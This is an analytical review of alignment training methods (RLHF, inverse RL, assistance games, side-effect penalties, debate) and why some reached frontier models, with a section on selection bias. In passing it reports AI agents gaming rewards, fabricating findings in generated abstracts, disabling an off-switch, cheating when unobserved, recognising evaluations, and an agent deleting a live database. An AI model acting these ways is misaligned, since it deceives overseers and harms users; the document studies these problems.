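Fine-tuning almost completely failed at multiplication because the reference answers contain no working, and it is hard to imitate a product without calculating it. It did best on the molecules, where reasoning may matter less. Inverse RL's small leads over automatic checks on multiplication and code are within the margin of error, and it also had more training steps than the methods it was compared with. The size of the judge mattered a great deal, as it had for Gao's reward models. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the code result fell from 87.8% to 71.8%.

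The judge also has to keep learning. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge was trained alongside the model, the abstracts stayed varied. Similarly, agents in the 2017 Pong experiment exploited a reward model that had received all its comparisons at the start.

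In the hardest test, which had no correct answers, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote an abstract from only the title of a real grant from the US National Institutes of Health, and a judge model with 235 billion scored it. People with a PhD in a biomedical field, or studying for one, then saw the real and generated abstracts side by side. They mistook the generated abstract for the real one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21% to 37% when frontier models wrote the abstract. The frontier models had not been trained on this task, so the comparison shows the value of specialised training more than the strength of the method. The trained model also learned to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings, which it must have made up, since it had only a title to work from. A reward learned from real abstracts favours text that looks like a grant application, just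 as the robot hand was rewarded for seeming to grasp a ball.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model infer the reward and write it as program code, which people can read and check. They tested the method on simulated robots, a gridworld and phone tasks, but did not use it to train language models.

Inverse RL is therefore better described as "partly tested" than as "failed to scale." The people who designed each method also ran its tests, and no developer is known to use a full version for a frontier model. Inverse RL's limited adoption has ordinary explanations. Supervised fine-tuning learns from the same demonstrations with less compute, and automatic checks work better where they exist. That leaves tasks with plenty of good examples but no reliable way to score a new answer, where the recent work is most interesting.

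### How an assistance game works

In inverse RL, the expert acts alone and the machine watches. An assistance game makes the machine a participant. In the definition used by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, the shared reward is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ the human's action, aᴿ the assistant's action and θ the goal, which only the human can see. The two players try to maximise the expected total

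J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

The sum runs over time steps t. The assistant gains only from progress toward the human's actual goal, so learning that goal can be worth some effort.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an assistant that buys ingredients for a cake. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting vanilla and 40% to chocolate. The right cake scores 10, the wrong one scores 0, and asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts the user. Buying vanilla straight away scores 6 on average, while asking first scores 9. The assistant should therefore ask unless it is more than 90% sure of the flavor, and this incentive requires no separate reward for asking questions. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which trains a model to produce single responses that people rate highly and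 so gives it little incentive to ask what the user means.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) argues that a similar calculation gives the assistant a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the assistant has a plan that is worth 10 to the user with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Going ahead is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the assistant first lets the user stop the plan, and the user stops it only when it is bad, the average rises to 8. AUP discouraged agents from disabling an off-switch by penalising the ability they would gain, whereas this assistant leaves the switch alone because the user's decision carries information the assistant lacks.

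The argument has limits. An assistant that is certain about the goal learns nothing from being stopped. An assistant that expects the user to make mistakes may also prefer to go ahead. In the example, it does so if the user would wrongly stop a good plan more than half the time.

The human can also act in ways that help the assistant understand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, adding a block at the side is the only good move for shape X, while for shape Y a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The robot starts out 25% confident that the person wants X, and she adds a block at the side. If the robot assumes, as in inverse RL, that she acts as though working alone, Bayes' rule raises its confidence in X to

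0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

The robot still thinks Y is more likely and completes it. No move was available to her that would have produced X.

In the assistance game, the human and the robot both know that the robot is trying to learn the goal. A human who wanted Y could have removed all doubt by putting the block on top. A robot that expects the human to choose informative moves will therefore read a block at the side as a sign of X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one move can be enough to identify the goal in a particular class of games, but most assistance games are harder.

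Assistance games are hard for two reasons. First, the assistant has to plan over its own beliefs as well as the world. Its belief is a single number when there are two possible goals but 999 numbers when there are a thousand, and a complete plan has to cover every belief the conversation might produce. Researchers consider exact planning of this kind intractable in general. Second, the assistant needs a model of how people behave, because the same action means different things coming from an expert, a beginner or someone trying to give a hint. RLHF avoids much of this second difficulty by asking people a question whose meaning is fixed in advance.

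### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer, often in small gridworlds where the human wanted something like lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in an environment based on Minecraft. A human wants to build a particular house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1. The assistant can help dig the foundations while knowing little about the house, but it needs to know a lot to help with the final decorations.

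The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm that had worked for RLHF. Paired with a simulated human, an assistant trained with standard PPO built 0% of the house. Early in training the assistant doesn't know the goal, so most blocks it places are wrong, and it mainly learns from the reward to do nothing. The best variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing correct ones. That assistant built about 7% of the house. The researchers point out that this is no longer an assistance game, and that it could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

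AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The search uses these predictions in place of the actual goal and human action, which it can't observe. For example, if the network gives a 70% probability that an empty location should hold a stone block, the search values placing one there at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

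With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house. The human needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% when the human worked alone. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO came from better training, not extra computation during use.

These results depend on how the human is simulated, so the researchers compared several human models with recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. A model trained only to maximise reward finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A model trained only to imitate the recordings was too slow, finishing 41% in ten minutes compared with 80% for people. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 26% in three minutes and 75% in ten. The researchers used this combined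 model to train the assistant they tested with real people.

In that test, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of building actions participants needed. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

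The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than the ratings suggest. The fine-tuned assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions, but its fine-tuning used only the nine recorded sessions in which an expert helped. The researchers searched 540 combinations of settings to get the best from this data, but nine sessions are very few. The study also didn't include an RLHF assistant. RLHF usually treats the problem as having a single agent, and people would have had to compare individual actions. More than half of these are usually movement, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The study therefore shows that assistance games can work in a complicated environment, but not that they work better than RLHF.

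It also doesn't show that assistance games would work on a language model. The closest parallel in the history of RLHF is its move from small problems to Atari in 2017. Assistance games made a similar move eight years later, so in 2026 it is too early to say that they failed to move to language models.

### Assistants for language

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how that next step might go. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a description of a task or a set of tests that a program must pass. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that only convinced the user it had succeeded would get little reward, because the judge would have access to the real goal.

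This would remove one incentive to deceive, but in a conversation the assistant would train on a language model's opinion of success, which it could learn to exploit as other models have exploited reward models. The Minecraft experiments avoided this problem because the researchers knew the plan of the house and could calculate the true reward.

Ma and colleagues, who include CIRL's lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, wrote that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They think the main obstacle is the assumption that the goal is fixed and comes from a known list. But a user may ask for cake ingredients, then decide on vanilla for twelve people, then rule out dairy. Their system, GOOD, keeps a set of possible goals written in plain language. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes goals, removes those that no longer fit, and ranks the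 rest by comparing them in pairs. The assistant acts on goals that win often enough and may ask about the others.

In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, GOOD matched users' intentions better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly. The users were mainly simulated. A language model did most of the judging, and people checked some of the results. GOOD applies the idea of an assistance game by prompting existing models, so it isn't a method for training frontier models. It also isn't claimed to find the best strategy.

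A rival approach leaves out the goal altogether. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, argue that questions interrupt people and that a coding assistant can often help without knowing what they want. It should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. Their training method takes code that people have written, picks a starting point, and finds the longest continuation that satisfies

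−log π̂(continuation | code so far) < η

Here π̂ is an ordinary language model and η is a threshold that the researchers choose. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, and the threshold corresponds to a joint probability of 0.5. The first three tokens have a joint probability of 0.65, and adding the fourth reduces it to 0.06. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

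Eighteen people tried the resulting assistant, and 78% preferred it to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had more than twice the success rate of the strongest competitor. The method needs no human feedback and no model of anyone's goals, so it is much easier to apply than an assistance game. But predictable code can still be wrong for the user's purpose, and an assistant that doesn't model that purpose can't detect the error.

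### What the shared mathematics shows about who "won"

If Christiano and colleagues are right that their method is a special case of CIRL, developers already use an assistance game in training frontier models. Ellis and colleagues classify direct preference optimisation the same way, because the human's actions only inform the machine about the reward. They also describe empowerment as a special case, with the human's freedom to act as a proxy for the reward.

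The special case leaves out most of what makes assistance games distinctive. In the 2017 experiments, the policy did not decide whether a question was worth asking. The method did choose its queries actively, which was the closest it came to an assistant that asks because it is uncertain, but Ziegler and colleagues later dropped this feature. The adoption of RLHF is therefore no evidence that uncertainty about goals makes an assistant ask useful questions or accept being switched off.

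The kinship with inverse RL is closer, because the methods share their central formula. Cai and colleagues start from the same expression for the best policy that Rafailov's group used to derive direct preference optimisation, with the original model's probabilities reweighted by exp(r/β). Rafailov's group put this into the probability that a person prefers one of two answers. Cai and colleagues use it as the probability that an expert writes a particular answer. To make the experts' answers as likely as possible, training has to change the reward in the direction

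(1/β) × [gradient of r on experts' answers − average gradient of r on the policy's answers]

Inverse reinforcement learning raises the reward for text that experts write and lowers it for text that the model currently writes. Once the two kinds of text are indistinguishable, these adjustments cancel and the reward stops changing.

If β is 1 and the original model assigns every answer the same probability, the formula becomes the exponential of one answer's reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all possible answers' rewards. With two options this is the formula from the Atari work, and with four it is the one Ziegler's group used for text. A demonstration is then like a comparison in which the expert's answer beat everything else the expert could have written. Christiano and colleagues describe their formula as a special case of an older rule, due to Luce and Shepard, for choices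 among any number of options.

This also suggests a practical reason why comparisons spread first. With two or four options, a computer can add up the exponentials directly. It can't do that for every possible text, so inverse RL with a separate reward model has to keep generating samples from a changing policy. This sampling accounts for much of the method's compute and instability. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem by adjusting the policy's probabilities directly, but it no longer works in the same way once a model reasons before answering, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

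The shared mathematics makes it hard to say that preference-based training beat inverse RL. Developers train models on both comparisons and demonstrations, usually one after the other, and supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of inverse RL. The number of successes therefore depends on how one groups the methods. But the success of one method isn't evidence for another just because they share a formula. The success of RLHF shows that developers can use this formula to train a large model on human comparisons. Whether full inverse RL can do the same with demonstrations is a separate empirical question, which experiments since 2024 have begun to answer.

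## How selecting cases by their outcome misleads

People usually start this comparison from the outcome. They notice that RLHF reached frontier models, look for methods from the same years that didn't, and ask what made the difference. This can produce a convincing explanation even when the feature it names had no effect. Several separate errors contribute, and correcting one doesn't correct the others.

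### Missing failures and chosen failures

Survivorship bias is the easiest of these errors to illustrate with numbers. In a hypothetical case, researchers try 100 toy methods, 60 of which share some feature. Five of the 100 methods reach frontier models, and three of those five have the feature.

| | Reached frontier models | Did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature (60 methods) | 3 | 57 | 5% |
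| Without the feature (40 methods) | 2 | 38 | 5% |

Methods with the feature succeed no more often than methods without it. But 60% of all the methods have the feature, and so do most of the five successes, so someone who sees only the successes may conclude that it helps. Correcting this mistake requires knowing about the 95 failures, many of which may be unpublished.

Even when failures are on record, a researcher can make the mistake of choosing which cases to examine by their outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time. Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba also warn in their 1994 textbook *Designing Social Inquiry* that researchers can't learn what caused an outcome by studying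 only cases with that outcome.

Comparing RLHF with side-effect penalties is better than looking only at successes, because it includes a method that didn't transfer. Medical researchers also select by outcome when they compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and they learn a lot from it, but they try to pick the healthy people without regard to the suspected cause. In the imaginary example, 57 of the 95 failures have the feature. That is 60%, the same share as among the successes, and a large enough random sample of failures would show the similarity. Side-effect penalties weren't picked at random. They were chosen for being different from RLHF, so the comparison is bound to turn up differences.

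Political scientists have this habit too. In *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, Gisselquist writes that they quite commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and constructing the paired comparison afterwards.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) left reward learning and scalable oversight out of DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* suite because, they explain, these were harder to specify as gridworlds. (Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people can't check often enough or well enough.) Preference-based RL belongs under both headings, so the suite had no environment for it. When people observe that preference learning reached frontier models and "gridworld methods" didn't, the contrast partly reflects this decision about which problems to include.

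### One success fits many explanations

Even an honest list of features will usually contain one that separates a success from a failure. Suppose we write down ten features and assign each of them to each method by tossing a coin, so that none has anything to do with success. A given feature is present in the success and absent in a single failure with probability ½ × ½, or 1/4. The probability that at least one of the ten fits this pattern is

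1 − (3/4)¹⁰ = 94%

With three failures, the feature has to be absent from all of them, which has probability ½ × ⅛, or 1/16:

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ = 48%

So adding two more failures helps, but we are still about as likely as not to find a meaningless explanation. The chance rises to 74% if we also accept explanations in which the success lacks something that all three failures have, such as a need for a baseline in the environment. Anyone who has read about these methods could easily list more than ten features, including how much computing each method needs, whether it makes products better, and who its inventors worked for. These percentages are only rough illustrations of the danger, because real features are not coin tosses and many overlap.

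Even a feature that someone named in advance can match success by luck. If exactly one of four methods has the feature, and it is irrelevant to success, it is equally likely to belong to any of them, so the chance that it belongs to the one that succeeded is 1 in 4. Statisticians often ask for less than 1 in 20 before they treat a pattern as more than luck. With one success and three failures, no feature can meet that standard, even if it separates them perfectly.

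A perfect match by luck becomes much less likely with more cases. With three successes and nine failures, there are (12 × 11 × 10) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 220 ways to choose which three of the twelve methods have the feature. Only one of them matches the three successes exactly, so the probability of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 220. Someone who searched through ten such features would still have at most a 10 in 220 chance (about 4.5%) of finding one.

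That calculation assumes the cases are independent. RLHF succeeded on story continuations, then summaries, then instruction following, but each team built on the previous team's work, so these can't count as three of the twelve cases.

### Why the outcome looks obvious now

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we would have expected it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, told different groups different endings, and asked how likely each ending had been. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending he had told them was true.

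Readers could make the same error with this contrast. It now seems clear that people can easily compare two texts and that nobody can define "doing nothing" for a chatbot. Finding out how clear this was beforehand requires reading what researchers wrote at the time.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems and suggested approaches to each. For scalable oversight, they proposed training a model to predict the reward from a limited number of labels. They thought this "may be eminently feasible" because many reinforcement-learning systems already contained something similar. They also expected problems with side-effect penalties, whether the penalty compared the outcome with the starting state or with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

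A careful reader in 2016 might therefore have picked the right method. But a page later, Amodei and colleagues gave a stronger endorsement to hierarchical reinforcement learning, calling it "a particularly promising approach to oversight". An agent at the top divides a task among sub-agents and rewards them for completing their parts. The published descriptions of frontier training discussed so far contain no such hierarchy. And most researchers Christiano spoke to at the time doubted even basic RLHF.

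The successful forecast was also partly a plan. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing their idea on Atari games, letting the agent request the score only a few times, and then on something like robot locomotion, with a person supplying the reward. A year later, Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on both kinds of task. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers, so their confidence in the method and their work on it can't count as two separate pieces of evidence that it had the right features.

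### What counts as one method

The success rate also depends on how one groups methods into families. "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" would be a fair description of TAMER and COACH, which learned from people's scores. But in practice the name now refers to the branch that reached language models, so the branches that didn't are no longer counted. "Side-effect penalties", by contrast, is named after the problem, so its success rate includes every attempt at that problem.

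Three reasonable labels for the successful family give three different results. "Value learning" here means any method that uses what people do or say to infer what they want.

| Label | Toy methods included | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons plus a reward model | The 2017 method | 1 of 1 |
| Learning from human feedback | The 2017 method, TAMER, COACH | 1 of 3 |
| Value learning | The 2017 method, TAMER, COACH, inverse RL, assistance games | 1 of 5 |

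The history is the same in each row, but a defender of toy research can choose the narrowest label and report complete success, while a critic can choose the broadest and report mostly failure. If the early systems of Akrour's and Wilson's groups count as separate methods rather than first versions of the 2017 method, the shares fall to 1 of 3, 1 of 5 and 1 of 7.

The mathematical similarity between these methods doesn't settle which label is right, because methods can share a formula and still differ in whether anyone has managed to run them on a large model. It is safer to use a grouping made before the outcome was known. In 2017, Leike and colleagues grouped inverse RL, learning from demonstrations and learning from human feedback as "reward learning". Developers now train frontier models on both demonstrations and comparisons, so two of the three branches are in use. The third, inverse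 RL, has shown promising results on smaller models.

### Untested methods counted as failures

Another error is to count every method that isn't in use as a failure. Of the four methods being compared, only preference-based RL is known to have had a full trial on frontier models. Counting the other three as failures gives a success rate of 25%, but if all three would have worked, the rate would be 100%. The public record is consistent with either figure or anything in between.

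Developers have strong reasons to try whatever might improve their models, so their lack of interest in a method is weak evidence against it. A company may also have tried a side-effect penalty, found it useless and said nothing, in which case outsiders could not count the failure. Both points justify expecting less of a method with no reported results, but they don't justify recording it as a failure.

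### A list made before the results were in

One way to avoid most of these errors is to start from a list written before the outcomes were known and follow up everything on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains such a list. It has 30 approaches, counting each one that has its own heading or paragraph: five for side effects, ten for reward hacking, six for scalable oversight, six for safe exploration (learning by trial without causing serious harm) and three for distributional shift (behaving well in situations unlike the training data). All four methods in the contrast are among these approaches or appear as examples under them, so comparing only those four leaves out most of the list.

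AI Safety Gridworlds includes four of these problems and adds four more. Two of the new problems are safe interruptibility, which requires agents that neither seek nor avoid being stopped, and absent supervisor, which requires agents that behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. The other two concern agents that can modify themselves and agents that face friends or adversaries. A list that runs to 2018 should also include debate and iterated amplification, two proposals for supervising systems more capable than their overseers.

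Amodei and colleagues didn't choose their five problems at random either. They wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the five as a subset drawn from a survey of 170 papers. But they couldn't have chosen the problems based on what happened afterwards.

#### The gridworld problems

There are results on the gridworld suite's problems from both ends of the period. Çağatan and Zhao tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B in the environments. None of these is a leading model today. They told the models the available actions but not the goal. The scores below are for the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The maximums are estimates, so a model can slightly exceed them.

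| Problem and environment | Agents in 2017 | Language models in 2026, lowest to highest | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility (off-switch) | A2C disabled the switch; Rainbow ignored it | −45.9 to 41.3 | About 40 |
| Side effects (box-pushing) | Both ignored whether they could move the box back | 22.8 to 34.8 | About 45 |
| Absent supervisor | Both cheated when unobserved | 0.4 to 13.4 | About 40 |
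| Reward gaming (Boat Race) | Both moved back and forth | −14.0 to 48.4 | About 45 |
| Reward gaming (tomato watering) | Both tampered with what they could see | 3.4 to 5.0 | About 15 |
| Self-modification (whisky and gold) | Depended on the learning rule | 43.8 to 47.9 | About 45 |
| Distributional shift (lava) | −78.5 and −72.5 | −54.7 to −6.5 | About 40 |
| Adversaries (friend or foe) | A2C nearly optimal; Rainbow weaker | 22.3 to 38.4 | About 40 |
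| Safe exploration (island) | Reached the goal, but entered the water over 100 times while learning | 43.7 to 46.0 | About 45 |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Çağatan and Zhao stopped each episode after 50 steps instead of 100. Some high scores are also misleading. The thinking version of Qwen3 did best on the off-switch test because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. The island scores don't measure safety during learning, which the island was supposed to test, because these models weren't learning.

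Still, the models do well on self-modification, adversaries and the island without needing any of the methods proposed in 2017. Leike and colleagues had expected something like this. They separated problems where the reward itself is wrong from problems where safer behaviour earns the agent more reward, which a better agent tends to solve anyway. The models remain poor at tomato watering and the absent-supervisor test, where the reward is wrong, but also at the lava test, which Leike and colleagues had put in the other group.

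If general improvements in models make a problem easier, the methods proposed for it may go unused without having failed. Classifying every method as either transferred or failed overlooks these cases. For the problems that remain, Leike and colleagues mentioned learning rules that are indifferent to interruption and a penalty on any statistical link between an agent's actions and whether the supervisor is present. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model with either method.

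#### Successes that few people count

The learned reward model is the clear success on the list, but researchers are still working on its weaknesses in 2026. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes periodically pausing training to collect experts' written comments and update the reward model, in order to correct over-optimisation.

But other items on the 2016 list also resemble present practice. For safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues suggested training a baseline policy on demonstrations and then limiting how far the agent could move away from it. This is close to supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. To make reward hacking harder, they suggested combining several rewards, and OpenAI says it trains on several reward signals at once. They also suggested that agents do more of their exploring in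 simulation, and developers now train agents in copies of real software.

These resemblances don't prove that the frontier methods came from the toy experiments. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from research on music and dialogue, and OpenAI doesn't say that preventing hacking is why it combines rewards. If we require a documented line from a toy experiment to a frontier model, one of the 30 approaches succeeded (3%), but if we accept resemblance, at least four did (13%). The usual contrast leaves out the other three because they became ordinary engineering rather than famous alignment methods.

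Other approaches are still used outside training. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", weaknesses planted deliberately to see whether an agent exploits them. Developers now test models in much the same way before release. Amodei and colleagues also warned that a capable agent might see through a trip wire and avoid it. This became a practical concern when Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated.

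Side-effect research has gone in several directions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP's penalty to choose among the actions a language-model agent proposes, without retraining the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block hard-to-reverse actions. It also describes a standard for connecting models to tools, under which developers can label a tool as destructive, but the label is only advisory.

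Researchers have also built tests from the problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) used five of the gridworlds and rewrote their safety problems as office tasks such as migrating a database. In the box-pushing world, the careless route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while the careful route earns 43 on both, so the agent gains only 2 points of reward by doing damage. *HarvestBench* (2026), which traces its origins to the 2016 paper, measures whether a model will give up some reward to avoid killing animals. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

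Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent's empowerment, a measure of how much it can influence its surroundings, though they warned that the agent might then break a vase just to remove the option of breaking it later. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead uses empowerment to measure how capable agents are. Assistance games, which the 2016 paper listed under side effects, have been tested in Minecraft. *The Oversight Game* (2025) uses a related game between a person and an agent to study when the person should step in.

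#### Debate and iterated amplification

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Like the other methods, it was first tested in small experiments, where debaters revealed information to help a limited judge classify images. It also had an appealing theory, in which, given a long enough debate, a judge who can check only simple steps could in principle settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this theory needs to centre on learning, since it is still unclear how to train a model to compute the right answers.

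Later experiments gave mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model, called a consultant, that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the comparison fairer by letting every model argue for what it believed. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

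Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of critic and judge models. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score (the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and on incorrect ones) by 7 to 16 percentage points. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them, though Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, as further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improves the accuracy of human judges, while its effect on weaker language models ranges from significant gains to losses.

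Sorting methods into successes and failures hides how far each one got. Debate would count as a failure, because post-training on tasks that are hard to check still relies largely on RLHF and AI feedback. But Elasky and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as debaters, which brought debate closer to frontier models than any side-effect penalty had come by the time Turner gave up on AUP. They tested debate only as a way of labelling answers, and its value in training is still an open question.

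Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. Researchers still treat it mainly as a proposal to compare their own work against. For example, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents its method as suited to tasks that are hard to break into parts.

A search by name could wrongly count *SAGE-32B* (2026) as a success for iterated amplification, because it calls its pipeline for training an agent "Distillation and Amplification". Its developers generated five million examples of a larger model using tools, including examples of correcting mistakes, and trained a smaller model on them. Their description doesn't mention breaking hard questions into easier ones, which iterated amplification relies on.

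### What one well-traced case can show

A historian of RLHF might reply that this arithmetic matters only to someone counting cases, and that following one method from its early use with video clips to its use in chatbots shows more about what each step contributed than a line of data on each of a hundred methods would.

Much of this is true. A single success is enough to refute the claim that toy results never carry over. Tracing can also use experiments within the case, such as the Pong runs without fresh comparisons. In those runs, the researchers compared the method with an altered version of itself, so the result doesn't depend on which other methods failed or why. Ziegler and colleagues dropped the ensemble and active queries, and the method still reached frontier models, so neither was necessary for its transfer.

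Tracing is also useful for methods that didn't transfer. We can tell only from Turner's account of leaving AUP that a failed experiment didn't prompt his decision. A success rate would not show this.

However, selection should concern even researchers who study individual cases and don't want to generalise, as Collier and Mahoney discuss in *Insights and Pitfalls*. One reason is that case studies are rarely about only one case. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, point out that researchers often bring in other cases informally, as background. For example, the claim that RLHF carried over because people find it easy to compare two texts implies that a method without this advantage would have done worse. Although the claim names only RLHF, the person making it probably has side-effect penalties in mind.

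A mechanism that worked in one method may not be enough to make another succeed. Deep TAMER also relied on quick human feedback, but it never became standard.

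## Which features predict that a method will carry over

A feature can predict transfer only if someone could have scored it before the outcome was known. "Scalable" fails this test, because people mostly call a method scalable once it has scaled. Explanations of RLHF's success tend to rely on six more specific features, each of which can be defined by a rule that a researcher could have applied in 2018. A feature could fit four methods by luck, so four are too few to confirm that any of these features predicts transfer. A clear counterexample would still be evidence against a feature.

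### Working from outputs and judgments

RLHF needs only a model's outputs and people's judgments of them. A method shares this feature if a researcher could calculate its training signal from a record of the prompts, outputs and people's reactions, without access to the environment in which the model acted.

Preference-based RL passes this test. So does inverse RL for text, where demonstrations are outputs and the effect of choosing a token is already known. Side-effect penalties fail because they need a description of the world and usually an action that counts as doing nothing. Assistance games also fail, at least in the form that worked in Minecraft, because the assistant trained alongside a simulated person in a shared world.

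This feature alone would predict that inverse RL became standard along with RLHF, but only the simplest form of inverse RL, supervised fine-tuning, did. TAMER and COACH also worked from behaviour and human scores, and developers adopted neither. Training with automatic checks lacks this feature, yet developers use it. To reward a coding agent for passing tests, a developer has to run the code, and developers now build copies of real software for agents to train in. Evidently, developers will use a method that needs an environment if they can build one and expect it to be worth the effort.

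### Better products and low cost

A method improves the product if users prefer the version trained with it in a blind comparison. Preference-based RL does this almost by construction. Inverse RL does it where good examples exist, and there is some evidence that assistance games do too, since people rated AssistanceZero well above a fine-tuned assistant. Side-effect penalties are the exception, because a user trying two agents on an ordinary task can't see the damage that one of them avoided, but may well notice that it is slower or more hesitant.

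Three of the four methods therefore have the feature, but only one transferred. Developers also adopt training that makes some answers less useful to the person asking, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals could still count as making the product "better" if the word includes protecting the developer's reputation. But if it covers anything a developer has a reason to want, every adopted method has the feature, so the feature can't help predict which methods will be adopted.

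The score can also change over time. In 2018 hardly anyone used an agent that could delete their files. Since Replit's agent deleted a live database, it has been much easier to imagine customers choosing a product because it avoids side effects.

Cost changes even more. A fair measure is the cost of the extra computing and human labour divided by the cost of training without the method. By this measure, preference-based RL was expensive in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labels for an Atari run cost about 1.4 times as much as the computing. It became cheap later because pretraining grew far more than the number of comparisons did. AUP would have scored better at the toy stage, since preparing its penalty took 22% of the training steps in SafeLife.

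Inverse RL seems to need more compute than fine-tuning but far less than pretraining. In experiments by Wulfmeier and colleagues, an inverse RL update that included generating fresh text took about 3.4 times as long as a fine-tuning update. Nobody has published a comparable figure for an assistance game on a large language model. Deep TAMER is the clearest case against using compute requirements as a predictor, because it learned Bowling on an ordinary laptop and still did not carry over to frontier models.

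### Capability and models of the human

Some people expect a method to carry over if its benefit grows as models become more capable. Testing this requires measuring the method's gain over the best alternative at several model sizes, since a stronger model does better at almost everything. The benefit of RLHF may not grow in this way. In the over-optimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues, the larger of two models gained less from RLHF because it started out better.

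It is hard to guess whether side-effect penalties would work better or worse with more capable agents. A more capable agent would predict the consequences of its actions more accurately, but it would also find more ways to lower its penalty without avoiding damage, as the robot did by putting the vase back on the belt. Inverse RL improved when researchers used a larger judge, but this doesn't show that it improves as the trained model grows. There are no results for assistance games across a range of language-model sizes.

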